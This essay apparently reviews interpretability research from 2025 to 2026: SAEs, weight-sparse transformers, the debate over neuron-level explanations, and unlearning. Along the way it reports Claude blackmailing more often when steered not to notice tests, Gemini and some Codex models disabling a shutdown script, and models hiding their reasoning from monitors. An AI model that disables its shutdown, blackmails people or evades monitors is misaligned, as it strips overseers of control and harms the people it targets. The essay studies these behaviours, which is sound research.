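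Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on a matching prompt suggesting a real user, then subtracted this vector while the model took the alignment tests. The measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that week, Nanda (2025) praised the technique as "incredibly stupid methods". The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. In 2024, Nanda's team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one, but they did no better. The obvious alternative to steering is to write more realistic tests, but that is hard to keep up because models can tell when another model has written the text.

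The vector behind the 8% figure might have contained something besides awareness of tests, such as a tendency to misbehave, in which case the researchers would have caused the behaviour they were measuring. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened. However, Lindsey's group found several vectors that completely stopped Claude from mentioning tests and didn't make it blackmail anyone. So either a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still suspect one, or the vectors that did increase blackmail had some other effect as well. Researchers can't settle this by picking the vector that produces the most blackmail, because they would be selecting for the result they were trying to measure. The experiment is good evidence that 0% was too low, but weaker evidence that Claude would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed the situations were real.

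A commenter asked whether Anthropic could steer the released model the other way, so that it always thought it was being tested. That might reduce misbehaviour for a while, but Anthropic would then depend on the model never detecting the steering.

### Gemini disables its own shutdown

In the second case, researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without using its internals. They gave it a computer terminal and a series of maths problems, with a command for requesting the next one. They told it that the machine would shut down after a certain request, before the model had finished all the problems. The shutdown script was on the same machine, and the model sometimes disabled it, occasionally even after the instruction "please let us shut you down".

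The DeepMind team wanted to know whether Gemini was protecting itself, as it appeared to be. They began by reading its reasoning, because experiments on the internals of such a large model are expensive. Gemini seemed confused. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it couldn't do both, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation there.

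The result makes a strong drive for self-preservation unlikely in this model, since such a drive should have led it to resist at least occasionally even after a clearer instruction. But Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate because those models are closed, but speculated that models specialised in programming might treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

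Neither case is mechanistic interpretability by the team's own definition, which requires both the use of internals and the aim of explaining behaviour. The team now works on anything that meets either condition:

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5; probes that detect misuse |
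| Without using them | Reading Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown | Ordinary machine learning |

The team no longer thinks that working with model internals is inherently more rigorous. It argues that interpretability researchers are still worth employing because they have practice working with internals and testing competing explanations of odd behaviour. This is plausible, though any careful scientist could have done the shutdown study in a day.

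### What the team thinks it did wrong with SAEs

Most of the disappointing results were already public by then, but the team's account added a description of how it had been working. For the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team tried to reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given level of sparsity. The researchers succeeded, but they thought they had learned very little about whether SAEs could explain a model's activations in an interpretable way. Zero error would have been ideal but was never realistic. Nobody could say how low the error had to be for any particular purpose, so reducing it didn't help them decide what to do next.

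The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could be used for. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. In one project, students studying why models invent facts found SAE entries that fired on people and places the model could recall facts about, and others that fired on ones it couldn't. Steering with these entries could make a model refuse to answer an easy question, or invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, they usually did better by collecting examples of it and training a probe. The team mentions one exception, a study in which SAEs detected personal information better than probes did, but even in that study probes did better when all the data was in English.

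The team also doubts that the remaining error is just noise from overlapping features. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, so some of the error consists of things the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives their behaviour in important ways, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Most successes in interpretability have concerned the clear structure. If this is right, researchers can often explain why a model did something without being able to rebuild the model from their explanations, and rebuilding it may be enormously harder.

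### What it wants people to work on instead

A companion post applies the method to particular problems, starting with explaining misbehaviour after it has happened. If a model adds a security hole to the code that monitors it, developers should react very differently depending on whether it was sabotage or a mistake, and if it was sabotage they will need evidence that convinces other people. Investigators of a single incident don't have to prove that a model contains no deception anywhere. Nanda had doubted in May that such a proof was possible. However, the method has little to offer if a model's misbehaviour is never detected.

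The post's other main aims are to help neighbouring areas of safety, for example by steering against evaluation awareness, and to stop a model that may be misaligned from doing serious harm. Monitoring is the most obvious way to pursue the second aim. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so a company could afford to run one on all its traffic and send only the suspicious cases to slower, more expensive checks.

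The team lists other research areas under these aims or alongside them. They include:

- using internals to influence what a model learns in training
- finding better proxy tasks, and searching for strange behaviour
- comparing two versions of a model
- extracting patterns from large collections of text
- getting AI agents to do interpretability research
- the basic "psychology" of models, meaning whether they have things like beliefs and goals

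Google DeepMind was especially keen to study models that reason at length, which it thought the field was neglecting. Existing tools mostly explain how a model produces one token. A model with 50 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence for each token, since each layer has an attention step and an MLP step. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and uses each in producing the next, the sequence can be about 100,000 steps long. Tracing the final answer back through the layers may show only that the model copied it from a few lines earlier.

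Students working with the team had treated whole sentences as the units instead. To measure how much a sentence matters, they had the model continue many times from just before it and from just after it, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If 40 of 100 continuations succeed from before the sentence and 85 of 100 from after it, the sentence raised the chance of success by 45 percentage points. This shows where the important step is, but researchers still have to find out how the model carried out that step.

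Work on training was similarly practical. In one project the team supervised, every example in the training data contained a misleading cue. The students had to stop a model from learning the cue, and they could not change the data. Their first ideas failed, including one that blocked changes to the weights in unwanted directions. They succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the activations during training. The aim stayed fixed, but the students had plenty of room to invent methods.

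### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary in 2024. In a personal essay from December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao disputed claims that full reverse-engineering was dead and gave two reasons to continue it.

The same behaviour often fits several explanations. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment gives only a little information and the overall picture can easily mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals false assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. The Gemini study was like debugging with printed messages. It worked because the model had written down its confusion, and a scheming model would have good reason not to write down its thinking.

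Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Developers can't predict when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works, but knowing why may at least give them a warning. The DeepMind team agrees that its methods might not transfer, but expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's. A reader who doubts this has a good reason to prefer Gao's plan.

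Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature fires, replace the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model gets. They can also test circuits by interfering with everything outside them. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder. Gao thought people had little incentive to make the tests harder, since a more rigorous paper may seem to report the same result as an earlier one. He wanted the field to reward rigour more.

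The two plans conflict over what to measure. Gao wants to measure how completely an explanation accounts for a network, while the DeepMind team thinks even ambitious work should be judged by what people can do with it. The team had already spent about six months improving a measure of completeness that turned out not to be very informative. Gao's measures are better than reconstruction error because they test the explanation itself, but scores on them could still improve for years before anyone knew whether the explanations were good enough to use.

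### A transformer with few connections

Gao's evidence came mostly from a new kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has a few dozen connections at most, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. This revives one of the three responses to superposition from 2022, which was to train models without it. Anthropic's team had given up on that approach because models with sparse activations still had polysemantic neurons. Sparse weights instead restrict each neuron to reading from and writing to a few entries of the residual stream, so it can't easily spread one concept over many of them.

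The researchers train a transformer much like GPT-2 on Python code. After each update, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually lower the fraction to a target, which is about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limit the activations, though much less, to about one in four.

To test whether this makes circuits simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they learned an on/off switch for every part of the model, where "off" fixes the part at its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer, and counted the connections in it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times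 smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The best example is the circuit that closes a string. In Python, a string that starts with a double quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for single marks. The model manages this as follows:

1. Early in the network, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
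2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes.

The circuit has nine connections. It still works when the researchers switch off the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they switch off the circuit. The "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 Small has about 25 attention heads with 64 channels each, or about 1,600 channels in total, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao points out that the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI built a new model to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

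A second circuit gave better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give 2/10 = 0.2 after ten tokens but 2/40 = 0.05 after forty. A simple list with one open bracket gives 1/10 = 0.1 after ten tokens, so no fixed cutoff can get both the long nested list and the short simple one right. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

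This would also pass the DeepMind team's test for work aimed at understanding, which requires a prediction that could have been wrong and explicitly allows examples designed to fool the model. The two sides disagree more about which models are worth studying than about what counts as a good result.

### What the sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The neurons and channels in the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine, so what else they do remains unexplained. Some of them also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues admit that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

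*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes weight-sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy", and the researchers doubt that they will ever match the best ordinary models. They are inefficient partly because training still calculates an update for every weight, including those it will set back to zero. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 Small, a weak model by 2025 standards, has over 100 million.

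OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, proposed two ways around this: finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability, and using a sparse model to explain a dense one. For the second, the researchers train the sparse model alongside the dense one and add "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each stage. If the translation is accurate, they can replace part of the dense model with the matching part of the sparse one and get nearly the same output. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose entries are the sparse model's activations, so, as with other SAEs, the explanation probably omits whatever the bridge loses. The results were promising but preliminary.

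Gao wants to use the approach to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and expects that studying it would show how to do the same for GPT-2. By this argument, a method that can't scale to large models may still be a necessary step. The DeepMind team saw no sign that models of this kind would become efficient enough to matter for the largest systems. Both could be right, in which case the choice of approach depends on how much time researchers have.

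*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 paper, has since reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. This partly answers the worry that the original circuits were unusually tidy, since the new study wasn't limited to three tasks.

A commenter on Gao's essay asked what "full understanding" would mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If people look up only the part relevant to a question, they still need to know that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If they settle for an answer that is probably right, the commenter saw no reason to still call the work ambitious. The essay doesn't define the term precisely. Gao thought that AI capabilities researchers had made very fast progress without a definition of AGI.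 That is true, but those researchers weren't trying to guarantee that something was absent.

Another commenter gave a better argument for Gao's side. Training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable, as Hubinger and Nanda had warned in 2022, so developers can train only lightly against pragmatic tools. A deeper explanation might help developers find and fix the cause of a problem, and it might also be less likely to become unreliable under such training. Nobody had yet shown either advantage in a large model.

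### Does planning for impact discourage discovery?

The longest argument under the DeepMind post began with Richard Ngo, who had defended basic research in the 2023 debate. Ngo now objected to choosing projects by expected impact, comparative advantage or whether they would pay off within ten years. Ngo argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that it is almost impossible to predict how they will help. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve misalignment and was mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. To Ngo, pragmatic interpretability seemed to be a step in that direction, though more principled than most of the field.

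Rohin Shah replied that some people believe many modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and he said most progress in the world happens that way. He named several lines of work that might prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's reasoning and developing AI control. AI control means getting useful work from models that might be misaligned without giving them a chance to do harm.

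Ngo then distinguished work that only has political effects, engineering that makes models safer, and science that would explain something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more science, and thought that engineering helps only if people get lucky and might do harm. Shah thought that engineering was clearly worth doing on average, even though any single project could backfire. Ngo withdrew his suggestion that pragmatic interpretability was a central example of giving up. Shah had assumed that anyone so doubtful about engineering must also expect disaster, and was surprised to hear that Ngo put the chance below 50%. By the end they disagreed mostly about whether incremental safety work does good on balance, which interpretability results can't settle.

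A third participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that the field had stopped trying to understand cognition when it began scaling up deep learning, but conceded that it is easy to make history fit such a theory.

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, gave a defense of curiosity at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field with the glassmakers of Venice. Around 1600 they were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. Then Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and showed it to the senate, which saw its military value and doubled his salary. He later pointed it at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it is the first example of intelligence that scientists can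 take apart and inspect completely.

One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious. He had been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed and changed the text. The change makes the story more accurate and closer to the DeepMind position, since Galileo had an important question and an observation that could answer it. His work still wouldn't meet a requirement for practical benefits within ten years.

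The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It says that some of the field should follow curiosity freely, and that its members disagree about how much. But it claims that interpretability already has more such work than it needs because researchers enjoy it, though it admits that this is hard to measure.

The two-week rule doesn't fit the work of Lindsey's group at Anthropic well. In one project, a student team asked "What is the Assistant?", the Assistant being the character that a chat model plays, and explored for a month or two without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character, and only then had a practical task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but don't help much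 along the way. The team reasonably replied that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. Students who have neither should probably take the deadline more seriously.

### Was the result foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course in public, since most people do it quietly. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted it would work. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said the community had followed the approach for years because it worshipped geniuses, Olah in particular.

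Hendrycks deserves credit for saying this early, and some of the practical methods the DeepMind team now recommends are close to the representation engineering he preferred. But it was fairly safe to forecast that complete reverse-engineering wouldn't arrive by 2025, and hardly anyone had promised it would. It was much harder to foresee that SAEs would reveal unexpected things in commercial models yet still perform worse than a linear probe, and researchers learned this by building SAEs. One reader thought the criticism of genius worship was valid for society in general. Another defended the idea that a few people have far more influence than the rest, but accepted that the community had undervalued simple methods.

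A more technical dispute concerned proxy tasks. One commenter thought current models were poor stand-ins for future ones, which will know when someone is studying them. Researchers can often extract a secret by starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is". That works on models that don't expect it, but will presumably work less well on more capable ones. The commenter therefore wanted researchers to build model organisms that do expect it and compare methods on those. The reply was that such models are fine for testing one specific weakness but poor for finding surprises, and the commenter largely agreed. The suggestion is useful because the method that works best on today's models may be the first to fail on later ones.

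### Two scoreboards

In May 2026 a blogger called Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the compromise was unstable. We can judge interpretability by whether it teaches us something about models or by whether it improves a chosen measure of safety. Yogesh thinks that a field which tries to do both will end up doing only the second, because a better number is easier to recognise than a better understanding. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying models' internals while competing with people who don't. Yogesh expects projects to survive if they beat simple methods, regardless of what they reveal about the model.

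Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic had just announced. It uses one language model to translate another's activations into English. Anthropic's researchers warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the translator might describe things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the tool may fail by both standards. That seems too harsh, because a tool that is sometimes wrong can still give people ideas to test in other ways, as Gemini's written reasoning did in the shutdown study. But using the translations as evidence on their own would be a serious mistake.

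The DeepMind team had tried to prevent the problem by counting a successful prediction as a proxy task, even if it doesn't improve any measure of safety. In principle this protects research aimed at understanding, but Yogesh is right to worry that a manager with a two-week deadline may still prefer the project with better measured results. *Toy Models of Superposition* would have been hard to justify under the new rules, since it used tiny artificial networks and had no immediate application. Yet it shaped most of the field's work for the next three years, including the work on SAEs that the DeepMind team came to regret, so both sides could cite it as an example.

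An academic research agenda from Oxford, published in January 2026, covers automated interpretability, in which AI systems do much of the work of explaining other models. It specifies in advance the intended applications and the baselines that the methods must compete with, which makes it harder for the researchers to fool themselves with a weak baseline. The applications could still be the wrong ones, but readers will be able to tell whether the plan failed.

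## 2026: programmes that still aim at complete explanations

People still have to choose what to explain, even if AI systems do most of the explaining, as the Oxford researchers hope. At least four programmes in 2026 aimed to explain all or nearly all of what a network does, and each focused on something different. One group at the company Goodfire went back to single neurons, while others there split up a network's weights or mapped the curved shapes that its activations form. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wanted to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights, whether or not anybody could read the calculation. The return to neurons caused by far the biggest argument.

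### Cats, cars and the letter V

*Zoom In* based its case for superposition on two examples from InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, its second author, withdrew both on 15 October 2026 in a 26,000-word essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean".

One example was neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 the authors had ruled out a shape common to both, because the images they optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, fur and bodywork. Cammarata now thinks those images misled them. An algorithm that maximises a neuron's activation will take shortcuts, and ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that parts of them appear in the images. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report on the essay for Chinese readers, describes two changes of method. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm close to the way real photographs activate the network,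 and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. They found that V shapes excite it, including pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The other example was the car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog neurons. On the new reading, those neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and has left-right symmetry, and they pass this information to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the network had supposedly stored the car. A research programme had relied on this circuit, the only one of its kind that Cammarata saw.

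The V explanation is useful because people can test it with simple drawings. In 2020, researchers put the curve detectors through seven tests, one of which was to build a working copy with weights set by hand. The V explanation should be tested in the same way.

Cammarata blames most of the remaining mess on InceptionV1's design. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Engineers have since found better ways to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata adopted these, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. The network stayed easy to interpret over a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for cars, and larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

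This is the strongest evidence in the essay. If networks pack unrelated concepts together because they run out of neurons, a better design of the same size shouldn't have helped so much. But the overlap may have moved to the residual stream, which modern image networks such as ConvNeXt (which the team also studied) have and InceptionV1 doesn't. Concepts that once had to share neurons could now share directions in the stream.

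Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this arrangement in language models, with superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Superposition everywhere would also produce too much interference. If that's right, Cammarata can be right about neurons and SAEs trained on the residual stream can still be useful.

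Another of Cammarata's experiments is less convincing. The team took an early layer of InceptionV1, cut its 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. Superposition supposedly predicts that the remaining neurons would each respond to a jumble of unrelated features, but all ten made sense and just covered more. One combined ten detectors for curves at different angles. However, superposition had appeared in the toy models of 2022 only when features were rarely active. Curves are everywhere in photographs, so the theory would be very unlikely to predict a jumble in a layer full of curve detectors.

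### How a neuron spreads

Instead, neurons usually go through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, then something related to that. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only that it detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

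The two accounts lead to different ways of working. Under superposition, researchers learn almost nothing from two things sharing a neuron, but if a neuron comes to respond to more things by recursive generalization, they can trace each addition back to the one before.

A patient investigator can link almost any two things after the fact. One chain in 高's report leads from rapeseed flowers, through yellow objects and dogs in flower fields, to broccoli, and reasoning that loose could justify any mixture of things a neuron responds to. Watching neurons during training is a better test because it establishes the order in which they start responding to each thing. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least interpretable neurons available, which did come to respond to related things. A stricter test would be to predict what a neuron will respond to next before it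 does.

The essay therefore proposes that researchers study a network's neurons and circuits directly, watch data flow through them, and have AI agents run experiments on a large scale to test each explanation. They would no longer begin by training a dictionary, which takes compute and leaves an error term. Arora and colleagues had already given similar reasons for using neurons. They also repeated Anthropic's experiment on naming the capital of a city's state, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

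### Ninety per cent of the poles

Cammarata's boldest numbers concern language models. In most current ones, each neuron multiplies two quantities that it reads from the residual stream vector *x*:

activation = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

Training sets the vectors *g* and *u*. The SiLU function hardly changes large positive numbers and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so *g*·*x* works as a gate. If *u*·*x* = −3, the activation is about −11.8 when *g*·*x* = 4 (gate open) and about 0.2 when *g*·*x* = −4 (gate shut). Because *u*·*x* can be positive or negative, a neuron can fire strongly in either direction, and Cammarata calls the two directions its poles.

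Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Some of this difference comes from better tools. The labels for a neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to include unrelated functions until somebody noticed that it often fires before the word "boat". The labelling tool had used only the preceding text. Some of the difference also comes from what Cammarata counts. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles. The share also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald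 Trump, for instance, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. Cammarata calls the percentages a rough pointer, and included them because early readers felt lost without a number.

### Goodfire tests one model

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It listed three ways in which neurons could have proved hopeless and tested each on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts.

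They first tested whether the model depends on a large number of weak activations, which would be very hard to describe. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training compute. Early scaling studies found that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of training compute. By that rule, a model whose loss rises 2.9% performs like one trained with a little over half the compute. This rough estimate looks much better than the 10% of training compute that OpenAI's researchers had estimated for their GPT-4 dictionary, but the two figures concern different parts of different models and aren't directly comparable.

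Next, Tigges and colleagues asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which it plays the same role. They call each group a mode. Counting modes differs from checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because a neuron may perform the same computation on texts that look unrelated. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. Some are still polysemantic by this standard, such as one that detects Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

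Finally, AI agents studied the neurons and wrote descriptions, which another model had to use. It did three things with them:

- It judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
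- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of the three results, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, and a description that is much too broad would pass. Leo Gao had the same problem in 2023 with the neuron for "don't stop" and "can't stop". The token-by-token test is harder to pass with a vague description. The third result is good evidence too, since a wrong theory of what a neuron responds to would seldom produce text that activates it more strongly than the examples from 10 billion tokens. All three results are strongest when neurons' activations are extreme, above roughly their 97th percentile or below their 3rd, which is also where the model depends on them most.

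### Larger models use more neurons

The Goodfire paper's results on ignoring weak activations all came from one model. By the end of November, an outside group had repeated that part of the work on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

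The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But large models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
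| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

So even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a reader would have to go through 286,000 labels to account for one token this accurately. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, as the 200 for subject-verb agreement showed. But the count is discouraging for full reverse-engineering, and it is rising.

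inneratom-ai also found a possible flaw in using mixture-of-experts models as evidence. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will look like specialists in code whatever they do. In two such models, simply sorting tokens into similar groups made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hadn't yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It did find that Goodfire had left out an expert that is always on. Counting it raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

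Tigges and colleagues claimed that neurons are a workable unit, not that a model needs only a few of them, so neither correction refutes their claim. The corrections do make the word "clean" harder to justify. The group next planned a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons, including OpenAI's in 2023, concern what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Jasmine Shone, who did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a recent Anthropic tool.

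One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by when it fires, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description of those cases doesn't reveal what they have in common.

They addressed three standard objections to neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that models encode information differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons to each other. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The third objection, that models spread each fact over many neurons, is correct.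 The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow them.

The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the lens that produced it. It also covers only what a neuron writes, which is a narrower question than what makes it fire. If both hacking and the Bible make a neuron fire and add "John", its output is easy to understand, but an auditor who sees it fire still can't tell which topic the model is processing.

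### Where neurons did worse

That ambiguity matters for detection, which Shone and Dunlap tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by the text that activates them, their automatic descriptions and the words they add, without any training or labelled examples. The researchers report that these neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. At steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

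So a company that already has examples of what it wants to catch should still train a probe, much as DeepMind's team found with SAEs. Neurons look more useful when nobody has examples yet, and using them doesn't require training a dictionary for each new model.

The researchers then compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had learned a backdoor or become broadly misaligned. Changes that stay within existing neurons are convenient to look for because the auditor can reuse the old labels.

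Their most interesting case concerns unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, here about hacking computers. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes an exam of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to pick A, B, C or D, which is what guessing gets. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

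Examining the neurons helped to show how the knowledge had survived. Some unlearning methods had made text about hacking scramble the model's later computation. Others let the model work out the answer, then suppressed it near the end by making neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times more strongly with one method. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Two other methods had pushed the activations in one overall direction, and removing this direction raised the share of right answers that ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

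A safety team could use this result right away, but the check that exposed the failure only compares probabilities and needs no interpretability. Researchers also already had good reason to doubt unlearning methods. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that accuracy on other forgotten facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The analysis of the neurons added an explanation of where the knowledge was hidden, which is useful for building an unlearning method that doesn't leave knowledge hidden in the model.

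### Potts, Hilton and Nanda

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were extreme in both directions. One enthusiast at OpenAI called it an important moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three less enthusiastic responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood, and thought the essay gave the public a misleading impression of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

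Potts's word "hunch" was fair in October, when readers had an essay presented as a working hypothesis and the audits behind it were preliminary. It is less fair after November because the two studies include experiments that could have failed.

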